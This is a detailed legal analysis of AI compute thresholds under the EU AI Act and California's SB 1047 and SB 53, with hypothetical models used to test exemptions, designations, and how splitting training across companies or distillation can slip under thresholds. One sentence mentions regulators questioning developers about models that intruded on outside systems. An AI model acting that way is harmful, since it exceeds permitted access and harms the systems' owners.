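| What the provider must show | That this model is weak | That something relevant has changed |
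| The Commission's response | It must accept or reject the arguments, with reasons | It must take the request into account, but can decline to reassess |
| Duties in the meantime | They apply once the model crosses the line | They have applied since the designation |
| After a refusal | No right to ask again | A new request after six months |

Model B's developer starts in the stronger position, because the Commission has to make the case for designating the model. It loses that advantage after designation. The developer of a model above the line can win its rebuttal before the heavier duties begin, but Model B's developer must meet them for at least six months. That period will be longer if the Commission is slow, since Article 52(5) sets no deadline for its answer.

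A developer must wait six months before asking again if the Commission has reassessed the model and kept the designation. If the Commission declines to reassess it, Article 52(5) does not clearly stop the developer from sending a better request the next day.

### If the Commission gets it wrong

Suppose the 81% came from a faulty test and Model B's real score for finding security flaws is 60%. The developer can't safely wait until November to present a corrected result. The error existed on the day of the decision, so it isn't a reason that has "arisen since", and the Commission could refuse the corrected result on that ground. The two months for going to court would have run out in early July.

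The best time to correct the error is before the decision. In its guidelines, the Commission promises a hearing only before it rejects a rebuttal, but the right to be heard in the EU's Charter covers any individual measure that would harm the person it addresses. Model B's developer should ask for the test settings and full outputs, rerun the test, and send back the results.

After the decision, the developer can write to the Commission and ask it to withdraw the designation. EU institutions can withdraw an unlawful decision within a reasonable time, and the six-month limit on providers' requests doesn't stop the Commission from reopening its own decision sooner. If the case began with an alert, the developer can at the same time send its results to the AI Office and ask it to pass them to the panel. Panel members can correct or withdraw the alert, but the designation would stand until the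 Commission changed it.

None of this extends the deadline for a court action, so the developer should prepare one at the same time. It can also ask the court to suspend the designation, but EU judges grant that only in urgent cases of serious and irreparable harm, and the cost of compliance rarely counts as such harm.

Until one of these steps succeeds, the developer has to comply, and as in a rebuttal it should start with the evaluations.

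## Self-certified exemption before training: California's SB 1047

In the EU, the developer of a weak model above the threshold must meet the heavier duties until it persuades the Commission to exempt the model. An earlier version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have let developers decide for themselves before training whether a model was exempt, and held them responsible for that decision afterwards. Legislators deleted this provision in June 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so the exemption was never used. It is still the fullest attempt to write an exemption for models that have not yet been trained.

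### How the clause changed

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, at first, to models likely to perform as well as those. Developers of these "covered models" would have had to secure them, be able to shut them down, and follow a written safety protocol. The March 2024 draft also required developers to assess, before training, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), this meant that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. Hazardous capabilities included helping to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, helping to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks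 on critical infrastructure, committing crimes autonomously that did as much damage, and posing comparably severe threats.

A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model if it put the safeguards in place first. Some critics overlooked this, including the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), which described the bill as requiring a positive safety determination before training.

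The 16 April amendments to *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so a developer could ignore the exemption and simply adopt the safeguards. The 5 June amendments relaxed the standard of proof. The developer no longer had to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, but had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one and would not come close to having one. A new definition added that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The phrase comes from auditing, where accountants give reasonable assurance about a company's books without checking every entry.

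The June amendments also dropped the performance criterion and limited the bill to models whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Two weeks later, the Assembly committee handling the bill proposed removing the exemption. Wiener accepted the change at the hearing on 18 June, according to CalMatters' transcript.

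### What the developer had to do

The draft of 5 June was the last to contain the exemption. It described only one way to claim the exemption before training, which was to compare the planned model with another model. A developer could exempt a planned model if it would score lower than an already exempt model on all relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The developer could also use a model below the threshold for the comparison, if that model "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities".

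The clause relied on benchmarks "relevant under" the definition of a covered model, but the California Legislature had deleted the only mention of benchmarks from that definition in the same amendments. Developers would have had to choose their own benchmarks until the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have created, issued guidance, which was due by July 2026.

The developer also had to allow a reasonable margin for safety and for later changes to the model, such as further training, new tools or the removal of safeguards. An ability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A developer therefore couldn't get the exemption by training its model to refuse dangerous requests, and a provider can't in the EU either.

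Next, the developer sent the Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, stating the basis for its conclusion. The developer didn't have to wait for a reply. The Division could review certificates and advise the state's Attorney General about possible violations, but it could not approve or refuse an exemption.

If an exemption proved wrong, a developer that had acted in good faith was protected as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until the safeguards were in place. This protection did not cover an "unreasonable" exemption, meaning one that was wrong because the developer had ignored foreseeable risks or weaknesses in testing. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards or testing body, had identified it by the time of release. The developer therefore had to keep up with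 others' findings after signing the certificate.

The developer of an exempt model still had to publish a price list for access and report some safety incidents within 72 hours, including any in which someone misused a hazardous capability.

A developer that wrongly relied on an exemption would have breached every duty it had skipped. A court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Since the draft covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been at least about $10 million and $30 million. Earlier drafts had based the penalty on the whole cost of development except labour, a figure that would have been harder to establish. People who suffered harm could claim damages, and a court could order the deletion of a model after an injury, damage to property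 or an imminent threat to public safety. A knowingly false certificate would also have been a crime.

### The argument over knowing in advance

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives two reasons for abolishing the exemption. It quotes CalChamber's complaint that developers face a "perpetual catch-22" because they must train and test a model to learn what it can do, but can't train it before making the determination. It adds that exempting some models above the compute threshold makes little sense because the bill treats such models as inherently risky.

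The June draft of SB 1047 let a developer train a model without an exemption once the required safeguards were in place, then test the finished model and claim the exemption based on the results. Developers therefore did not face a catch-22 in which they needed an exemption to train a model and a trained model to get the exemption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already pointed out in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that no developer needed an exemption to train.

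CalChamber had a stronger argument when it doubted that anyone could give reasonable assurance about an untrained model. A forecast covers only the abilities a developer thinks to look for. If every developer had needed to rule out all dangerous abilities from first principles, this objection would have been a strong reason to drop the clause.

In *Thoughts on SB-1047* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that perhaps three organisations would be training models that might turn out stronger than every exempt one. Only those three would have to adopt safeguards and test the finished models, and other developers could cite the results to exempt their weaker models. Greenblatt also expected the first models above 10^26 FLOP to lack hazardous capabilities, so exemptions would be common even at the frontier. That expectation would be harder to defend in late 2026, when the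 Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had intruded on outside systems. Even if it were wrong, developers could still exempt new models that were weaker than an older exempt one.

The committee's second reason conflicts with its own analysis, where it accepts that models at 10^26 FLOP "may end up being completely harmless" within a few years. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the compute threshold for everyone from 2027. This would not have helped a weak model before then, or one trained inefficiently with a very large amount of compute.

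In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, written shortly before the exemption was removed, Mowshowitz argued that it had done "an excellent job" of sparing harmless models and that opponents had deliberately misrepresented it. Greenblatt, commenting in July, thought the removal made compliance notably more expensive without improving safety. He wrote that developers could still argue in their safety protocols that a model was too weak to be dangerous, but that those behind the frontier could no longer settle the matter before training.

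The extra expense would have been small for models covered by the final bill. The largest new cost was probably the annual audit. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* cites a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance of an audit being available for under $500,000, which is at most 0.5% of the cost of a $100 million training run. For a model like A, whose compute would cost about $10 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, the same audit would cost 5% of that amount every year. An exemption therefore matters more under a low threshold like the EU's.

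### Model A under the clause

Model A, at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been far below SB 1047's threshold. Suppose instead that a state copied the June clause with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and no cost condition, and that another developer had already tested and exempted an older model. The older model scored 60% in science, 58% in mathematics, 52% in software engineering and 47% at finding security flaws. Model A's developer forecasts scores of 53%, 50%, 45% and 41% in the same areas.

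Model A scores lower on all four tests, so its developer can sign the certificate in March 2027 and start training in April without the safeguards. The developer couldn't have used Model B for the comparison, although Model B is stronger in every domain. Model B matches the best models at finding security flaws, so it doesn't manifestly lack hazardous capabilities.

Because the requirement covers all the benchmarks, a single result can disqualify a model. If the older model had scored 40% at finding security flaws, Model A would have failed by one point despite trailing on everything else. Greenblatt suggested relaxing this requirement because benchmark results are noisy. A sensible rule might allow a slightly higher score on ordinary subjects but not on tests of dangerous abilities.

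The critics' argument is stronger if the developer plans to add reasoning training. As in the EU example, that training could raise Model A's science score to 82%, well above the older model's 60%. The older model's developer also had to allow for such changes, so its exemption might already cover them. But two models with similar scores may not improve equally, and a developer can't be sure how much their improvements will differ until it has a model to train further.

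A test of the finished model would catch most bad forecasts, but the draft required one only from developers that had trained without an exemption. Model A's developer would finish on 20 June and have until 20 July to report an error, with no duty to look for one. If it didn't test the model and discovered only in August that Model A was good at breaking into networks, it would have missed the deadline for the good-faith protection, and it couldn't recall any parameters it had published in July. To fix this, Model A's developer should have to repeat the four comparison tests before release and submit the scores.

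Errors could also spread from one exemption to the next. Greenblatt asked what would happen to a developer that had relied on another company's exemption if a court later overturned that exemption, and the draft did not address this. The developer might lose its own exemption because of a mistake in tests it had never seen.

The definition of a hazardous capability made this worse. A capability was hazardous only if it enabled a harm that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model that failed to qualify for the exemption, so anything people could already do with exempt models no longer counted. If the older model had wrongly received an exemption despite being able to help attack a power grid, Model A could have offered the same help without counting as hazardous. Mowshowitz welcomed this baseline because the previous one, a world without any covered models, could have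 made ordinary productivity gains look dangerous. A better baseline would have included an exempt model only after someone other than its developer had checked the tests.

### Developer's certificate or regulator's decision

Both procedures would release Model A, but they place the cost of delay and the cost of mistakes on different people.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 draft | EU rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
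| Who decides | The developer | The Commission |
| When relief starts | When the developer determines that the model qualifies, possibly before training | When the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the arguments |
| Model A's period under the heavier duties | None | From 28 May to 1 September 2027 in the earlier example |
| Who has to act on a bad claim | The Attorney General, by suing | The Commission, by rejecting it |
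| Highest fine for a first breach by Model A's developer | About $1 million, plus any damages | €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher |

Self-certification is faster than a regulator's decision but gives the developer less certainty. Model A's developer could build a business on its own certificate and a court could later consider the certificate unreasonable, whereas a provider whose arguments the Commission has accepted can rely on the decision until the facts change. Greenblatt's support for SB 1047 depended on developers being able to claim exemptions for clearly non-hazardous models without courts later overturning them.

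Liability also has to be large enough to discourage careless certification. A penalty of 10% of compute cost falls as computing gets cheaper, and at Model A's size it might be less than the cost of complying. Damages could be far larger, but a small company can't pay for a $500 million disaster. According to Mowshowitz's guide, the version of SB 1047 that reached the governor limited the main penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk and dropped the perjury provision. If the exemption had survived alongside those changes, a developer that signed a false certificate might have faced no fine until the model caused harm.

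A regulator could combine the two approaches by publishing a list of exempt models with their test scores and letting developers certify for themselves that a planned model will be clearly weaker than one on the list. The regulator would decide any other exemption claim. Model A's developer could then certify its own model and start training, while Model B's developer would have to wait for an official to examine Model B's skill at finding security flaws.

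## Splitting training among runs, models and companies

A compute threshold applies to one model at a time, so whether a model crosses it depends on what the law counts as one model and whose computation the law adds together. Developers routinely train in stages, build on each other's models and use large models to train small ones. Any of these practices can leave a capable model below the threshold, even if nobody intended it.

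*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can make a model more capable with less training compute: fine-tuning, reusing one model to train another, enlarging an existing model, and spending more computation on each answer. The European Commission later published guidelines that settle some but not all of the points the paper raises.

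### Successive runs by one developer

A developer may stop training and resume months later because it had chips for only part of the year or wants to add recent data to a model already on sale. In the EU, the compute from both periods counts toward one model, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main pretraining run as work on the same model. A developer that uses 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP in spring and another 5.0 × 10^24 in autumn, continuing from the saved parameters, has one model at 1.1 × 10^25 and must notify the Commission. If it starts again from scratch in autumn, it has two models, both below the 10^25 threshold.

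Work that others do on the provider's behalf also counts. A company that hires one contractor for pretraining and another for fine-tuning is the provider of the resulting model and has to add together the compute used for both. When several organisations build a model as a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it decides case by case.

Adding up the stages can also push a model over the threshold when it is no longer advanced. A model that starts at 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP and gets another 1.0 × 10^24 of training every year will pass the threshold in its fifth year, when it may be far behind the best models. Its provider would then have to rebut the presumption.

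The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also adds up the compute one developer uses across training stages. Earlier American texts were less complete. Pistillo and Villalobos couldn't tell whether Executive Order 14110 counted fine-tuning. The final version of SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as newly covered only if its developer used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune a model that was already covered. Pistillo and Villalobos read this to mean that a model that started below 10^26 operations would have stayed outside the bill however much fine-tuning followed.

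### Further training by another company

Adapting an existing model is far cheaper than training a new one, so many companies do it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. No regulator could supervise each one as a new model.

The Commission therefore treats a downstream modifier as a provider only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again compute, and a modifier that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute becomes the provider of the modified model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, it compares its own compute with a fixed number set for the kind of model it started from.

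| What the modifier knows about the original | Compute above which it becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| The training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that compute |
| Compute unknown; the model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25 |
| Compute unknown; the model doesn't have systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23 |

The main test is relative because training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same amount of data takes ten times as much compute. A fixed threshold would catch small changes to large models and miss large changes to small ones.

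In the European Commission's guidelines, the one-third threshold is only an "indicative criterion". A modifier above it can argue that little has changed without having to overturn a legal presumption, and the Commission can argue that a modifier below it has changed a great deal. Some summaries make the rule sound firmer. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), from the law firm DLA Piper, describes a significant change as generally "presumed" above one third. *EU Commission* (Orrick, 2025), from another law firm, states that the modifier becomes the provider at that point, and the Commission's own FAQ is almost as categorical.

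#### Model C

Model B took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Another company trains it with a further 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a third of that amount (3.0 × 10^24), and sells the result as Model C. Under the indicative test, that company isn't a provider and doesn't have to notify the Commission. Model B's developer doesn't have to either, because it didn't do or commission the extra training and its own total is still 9.0 × 10^24. But Model C took 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the EU threshold.

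With 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, the second company would be a provider. Providers have to count the compute used to train any existing parameters they build on, so its total would be 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP and it would have to notify the Commission. The two cases differ by less than 2% of the total, well within the 30% error the Commission allows in estimates.

If the second company doesn't know Model B's compute and can't estimate it, its limit drops to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, because Model B isn't in the systemic-risk class. The company has used almost 90 times that amount, so it is a provider and takes on the ordinary documentation and copyright duties for its modification. It still can't tell whether Model C is above 10^25 FLOP, because that calculation also requires Model B's compute. The AI Office can get that figure from Model B's developer. The second company may not be able to, because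 the FAQ lists computational resources among the documents for authorities but not among those for downstream companies.

The two tests also count slightly different things. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the guidelines limit "training compute" to operations that directly update the parameters. If Model C's maker also used 4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate private training text, it could leave that compute out of the one-third comparison, although including it would bring the total to 3.3 × 10^24 and put the company over. The same compute would count towards the 10^25 line.

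A case like Model C deserves more attention than one where the original model already has systemic risk. The Commission justifies the one-third line partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should account for smaller modifications in its own assessment. Model B's developer doesn't have to make such an assessment, so nobody has to examine the effects of the further training.

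#### Is one third the right fraction?

Pistillo and Villalobos calculated how much extra training compute produces a detectable general improvement. Test results for language models vary by about 1%, so they looked for a 2% fall in prediction error, which they could distinguish from noise. Under a published scaling law, in which error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, a 2% fall takes 14.4% more compute, which they rounded to 15%. By the same formula, the one-third increase that the Commission uses as its threshold reduces error by about 4%, well above the smallest change that researchers could detect.

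The calculation assumes that the extra compute goes into more of the same training. Reasoning training can improve a model much more with less compute, as it did for OpenAI's o1. In another example, from Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That training used about one fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. An outside company that gave an open model the same training would be under the one-third line, yet few people would deny that the model had changed significantly.

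The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold currently and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, which would bring more modifiers above the threshold. A lower fraction would cover them sooner, but it would also cover companies that had only added data in another language.

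Regulators could avoid choosing a fraction by measuring how much a modification changes the model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues propose comparing the two versions' capabilities, or their answers to the same questions. They also consider indirect measures such as compute and data. Direct comparison suits Model C well, because an official could see whether it was better than Model B at finding security flaws. But the modifier would have to run the tests before it knew whether the law covered it, and the Commission wanted to spare small companies that burden.

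#### Two modifiers in a row

The guidelines don't define "original model" when several companies modify a model in turn. A fourth invented model, Model D, was trained with 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP and has systemic risk. One company adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, and a second adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to that version, for a total of 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

| How to read "original model" | One third | First company, 1.2 × 10^25 | Second company, 1.5 × 10^25 |
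|---|---|---|---|
| Model D, for both companies | 1.33 × 10^25 | Below | Above, so it is a provider |
| The version each company received | 1.33 × 10^25, then 1.73 × 10^25 | Below | Below |
| Neither company knows or can estimate the compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | Above, so it is a provider | Above, so it is a provider |

On the second reading, the two companies together increase the model's training compute by more than two thirds without either becoming a provider. Each further modification would also raise the limit for the next. The order matters too, because the company adding 1.5 × 10^25 would have become a provider if it had gone first.

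The first reading fits the guidelines better. The first company made no significant change by the Commission's own test, so its version isn't a new model, and only Model D has an original provider. The Commission's reason for using a fraction also supports this reading, since the first company's training didn't add parameters and so didn't make later changes need more compute. On this reading, the second company has to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties, because the guidelines presume that a significantly modified version of a systemic-risk model has high-impact capabilities.

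Even so, the first company used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on the model, more than the threshold, and has no obligations under the indicative test. The guidelines also leave open whether one company's successive modifications are counted together. If the first company had done both rounds itself, it would have used 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would be odd to judge each round alone when the Commission adds up all the stages of an original provider's work.

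#### Who did the training?

Many providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service while the provider keeps the parameters. The Commission decides case by case whether the provider or the customer modified the model, and says that control of the parameters may be an important factor. If Model C's maker had used such a service, the Commission could attribute the extra 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to Model B's developer. The two would then count as a single model at 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, and Model B's developer would have to notify the Commission.

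California has no one-third rule. Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is a person that has itused, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the definition of a frontier model. If one company trains a model with 9.0 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds another 9.0 × 10^25, the total is 1.8 × 10^26, but neither has used more than 10^26. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative over initial training and later modifications, which is right when one developer does both.

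The law is less clear about corporate groups. The statute combines affiliates' revenue but doesn't mention affiliates when it measures compute. Under a literal reading, two sister companies that each used 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model would both fall below the compute threshold. The Attorney General could argue that one had acted for the other, or that they were really one developer, but no court has considered the point.

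### Distillation

Classic distillation trains a small "student" model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone. Developers distill models mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. For example, Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth.

The savings in training compute can be large, but estimates vary widely. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving from reusing models at up to about tenfold. Their evidence includes Microsoft's Orca, which used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and game-playing programs that, with the help of teachers, matched others in 9.58 times fewer training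 steps. But some of their examples are of savings in model size or training steps rather than compute, and in the experiments they plot, the best students needed 60% less compute for the same performance, a 2.5-fold saving.

The Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total but includes the compute used to generate private training data. Suppose Model D has 4 × 10^11 parameters and teaches a student with 10^11 parameters, using 5 × 10^12 tokens. Training the student takes 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Running Model D over the same tokens takes 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The guidelines mention generated data but not a teacher's probabilities. Computing those probabilities contributes to the student's abilities, so it should count under the general rule. The student's total is then 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

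#### One model or two

The guidelines also treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends. So if Model D's developer makes the student, the two might count as one model.

| Who trains the student | Treatment | Training compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company | A new model | 7.0 × 10^24 | Below the line |
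| Model D's developer | A new model | 7.0 × 10^24 | Below the line |
| Model D's developer | The same model as Model D | 4.7 × 10^25 | Above the line |

The wording of the exclusion supports treating the student as a new model. The exclusion covers the teacher's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently considered cases where teacher and student are legally one model and still left out the teacher's training. Read literally, though, the exclusion would let a developer train a model with 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, use it to teach an updated copy of itself, and drop the original training from the count. That would contradict the Commission's rule that all compute directly updating a model's parameters counts.

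One way to reconcile the two rules is to look at the student's starting parameters. If the developer makes the student by trimming Model D or continuing to train its parameters, the student inherits Model D's training and should count as the same model. If the student starts from random parameters and has its own large pretraining run, it begins a new lifecycle under the Commission's definition. This reading gives the exclusion a sensible purpose, and the classification doesn't depend on which company trained the student. The guidelines don't state this distinction, so Model D's developer can't rely on it with confidence. Orrick's summary that the original provider's later development is "never a new model" is accurate for fine-tuning but too broad for a student pretrained from random parameters.

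If every student counted as the same model as its teacher, a student small enough to run on a phone would carry systemic-risk duties, and its weaker capabilities wouldn't exempt it while Model D remained classified. Treating every student as a new model could instead let one nearly as capable as Model D avoid those duties, although the Commission could designate it individually, as it could Model B.

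#### Teachers that stay inside the company

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold but markets only the student. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned raised the same possibility for teacher models kept off the EU market, but doubted that it would work because the EU AI Act can also classify a model by its capabilities.

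Under the guidelines, internal use of a model can also count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product for others. A teacher model whose main purpose is to produce a commercial student model seems to meet that description, although the Commission hasn't given this example. If the teacher does meet it, it needs its own notification even if no customer ever uses it.

SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, but a company that trains a teacher model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. A student model that starts from random parameters and takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train isn't a frontier model, because training it doesn't modify the teacher. Its release therefore needs no transparency report. A trimmed and retrained copy of the teacher would be a modification, so California would count the teacher's training operations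 toward the copy's total.

### Merging and enlarging models

Merging combines the parameters of two or more trained models, often by averaging them. Developers use it to join separately trained skills, such as coding and a particular language, and it takes hardly any compute. If Model B's developer merged it with another model that had taken 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission would count the compute used to train both models, for a total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to notify.

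When two models are merged, they often come from the same pretraining run, and it then makes sense to count that run once. The guidelines don't address this.

An outside company that merges the same two models uses almost no compute, far below the one-third threshold. It therefore isn't a provider under the indicative test, and the rule about combined parameters doesn't apply. To treat it as a provider, the Commission would have to show, without relying on compute, that the merger had significantly changed the model. SB 53 refers to modifications of a single earlier model and has no rule for adding several together.

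Enlarging a model means adding new parameters to a trained one and continuing to train. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because it keeps what the smaller model learned. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. A model that would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch could then take between 3.6 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the method might or might not bring it below the EU threshold.

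When one developer does all the training, both the EU and California count the small model's compute along with the rest, but this adds little to the total. In one experiment, the enlarged model needed about half the usual compute, and the small model it grew from accounted for only 1%. Most of the saving comes from more efficient training, so counting every stage doesn't cancel it. If an outside company enlarges Model B, the one-third rule applies as it did for Model C.

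### More computation at the time of use

A developer can also improve results after training by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. Companies have a commercial reason to offer this, since some customers will pay more for a better answer to a hard question.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model can reach the same performance with about 99% less training compute if it uses 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request than usual. Gains then level off for most tasks but continue in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to 1 million times more compute per request can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

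On one mathematics benchmark, generating ten times as many answers helped about as much as five times more training. If this held for Model B, it could do such problems about as well as a model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while its training total stayed at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The method works best when answers are easy to check, because otherwise it's hard to pick the right one. It also multiplies the cost of every request, and Pistillo and Villalobos give this as a reason developers may not use it to stay under a threshold. That reason is weaker for rare, valuable tasks, where one good answer may be worth a thousand times the normal price.

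Neither the EU nor California counts computation at the time of use towards its threshold. Ansari compares the AI Act, the revoked Executive Order and Britain's non-statutory approach, and finds that none imposes a duty based on it. The EU can still take it into account in rebuttals and designations, because tool use and actual performance bear on both. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 scores much higher with tools than without them.

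Combining several models to answer a question is harder to classify. Harned describes an experiment in which six openly available models, working on each other's answers, beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of which replies people would prefer. That result is little evidence of dangerous abilities, but the arrangement still raises a legal problem. If the six remain separate models inside one product, there is no combined total to compare with the threshold. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this kind of uncertainty to the Commission's guidelines, which don't clearly define an AI model and so leave unclear where the model ends and the surrounding system begins.

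### Possible avoidance and documented cases

Pistillo and Villalobos show how these techniques could affect a threshold, but they don't document any developer using them to avoid one. They also acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. Epoch AI's examples are real products, but it says distillation spread because it makes models cheaper and faster. It mainly objects that compute totals miss much of what now makes models capable, which would be true even if every developer were trying to comply.

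A training compute total just under a threshold is weak evidence that a developer intended to avoid it. Anthropic, for example, has recommended a lower threshold, although most of its 2026 models are under the higher one. Evidence of avoidance would have to show that a developer changed its training plan because of the law.

No regulator appears to have accused anyone of this. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* doesn't mention split training in its account of the AI Office's August 2026 requests. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because developers seldom publish how much compute they use and the Commission only recently gained the power to fine them.

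## Rules and checks against splitting

Neither company that trained Model C has to notify the Commission, although the model is above the EU threshold, and the second company may never have thought about the law. To cover such a model, legislators could add up all training on the same parameters, add up the training of affiliated companies, ban arrangements made to avoid the threshold, or cover any arrangement with the same result as one large run. Older laws on cash deposits, mergers and online platforms use versions of these rules.

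### Four rules applied to Model C

A rule that added up all training on the same parameters, whoever did it, would cover Model C without any inquiry into motives, but it would also cover far too much. Model D is already at 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that trained it further to write better Danish would be over the threshold from the first hour.

The rule therefore needs a minimum contribution. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States count fine-tuning towards its old 10^26 threshold once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. For Model B, 15% is 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP, and Model C's maker used more than twice that. The EU could keep its one-third test for models that already have systemic risk and apply the 15% test when further training first takes a model over the threshold, since nobody has assessed the risks of such a model. Earlier companies' additions would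 have to count towards the 15%, or several companies could each add 14% and avoid the duties. But the duties would then sometimes fall on a company that had added very little. That company would also need to know the earlier totals, so developers would have to pass on their compute figures with their models.

Adding up the training of affiliated companies is simpler, because ownership records show who controls whom. It would close the possible gap in SB 53 for sister companies that train the same model, but it wouldn't affect Model C, whose two developers are unrelated.

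Under a purpose test, the authority would have to show that the companies divided the work to avoid the threshold. Model C would stay outside the rules unless emails or training plans showed that purpose.

An effect test would cover Model C whatever the companies intended, because its parameters have had as much training as a single run of 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP would have given them. The test is much harder to apply when the authority compares abilities instead of compute, because a developer with better algorithms also gets a stronger model from less training. The test can't easily separate good engineering from avoidance.

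Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators adjust for the compute that a technique saves. For a model trained with the help of another, they suggest a saving of up to about tenfold. At tenfold, a student model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 3 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. At the 2.5-fold saving that some of their own evidence supports, it would count as 7.5 × 10^24 and stay below. Because the factor is this uncertain, a legal duty shouldn't depend on it.

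| Rule | What the authority must prove | Model C | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up training on the same parameters | The compute of each stage | Covered | Catches small changes to large models |
| Add up affiliated companies | Common control | Not covered | Misses unrelated companies |
| Purpose test | An intention to avoid the threshold | Not covered without evidence of a plan | Evidence of intention is usually inside the company |
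| Effect test | The same result as one large run | Covered on compute, arguable on abilities | Can penalise efficient training |

### Cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to arrange transactions "for the purpose of evading" such reports, to attempt to do so, or to help someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the conduct is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

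The ban covers transactions of any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days, according to *Appendix G* from FFIEC, the council that sets common standards for US bank examiners. A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution, so dividing a deposit between two branches achieves nothing, even if nobody can prove a motive.

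To convict someone of structuring, prosecutors have to prove the purpose of the deposits, and a pattern alone isn't enough. The FFIEC warns examiners not to assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. They should look at the account's history and the nature of the transactions.

A similar ban for AI would cover both a developer that handed the last stage of a training run to a friendly company to stay below the threshold and the consultant who designed the plan. It would be harder to enforce than the cash rule because banks see the money and must report it, while nobody outside the developer has a general duty to report training runs. Developers also have ordinary engineering reasons to train in stages.

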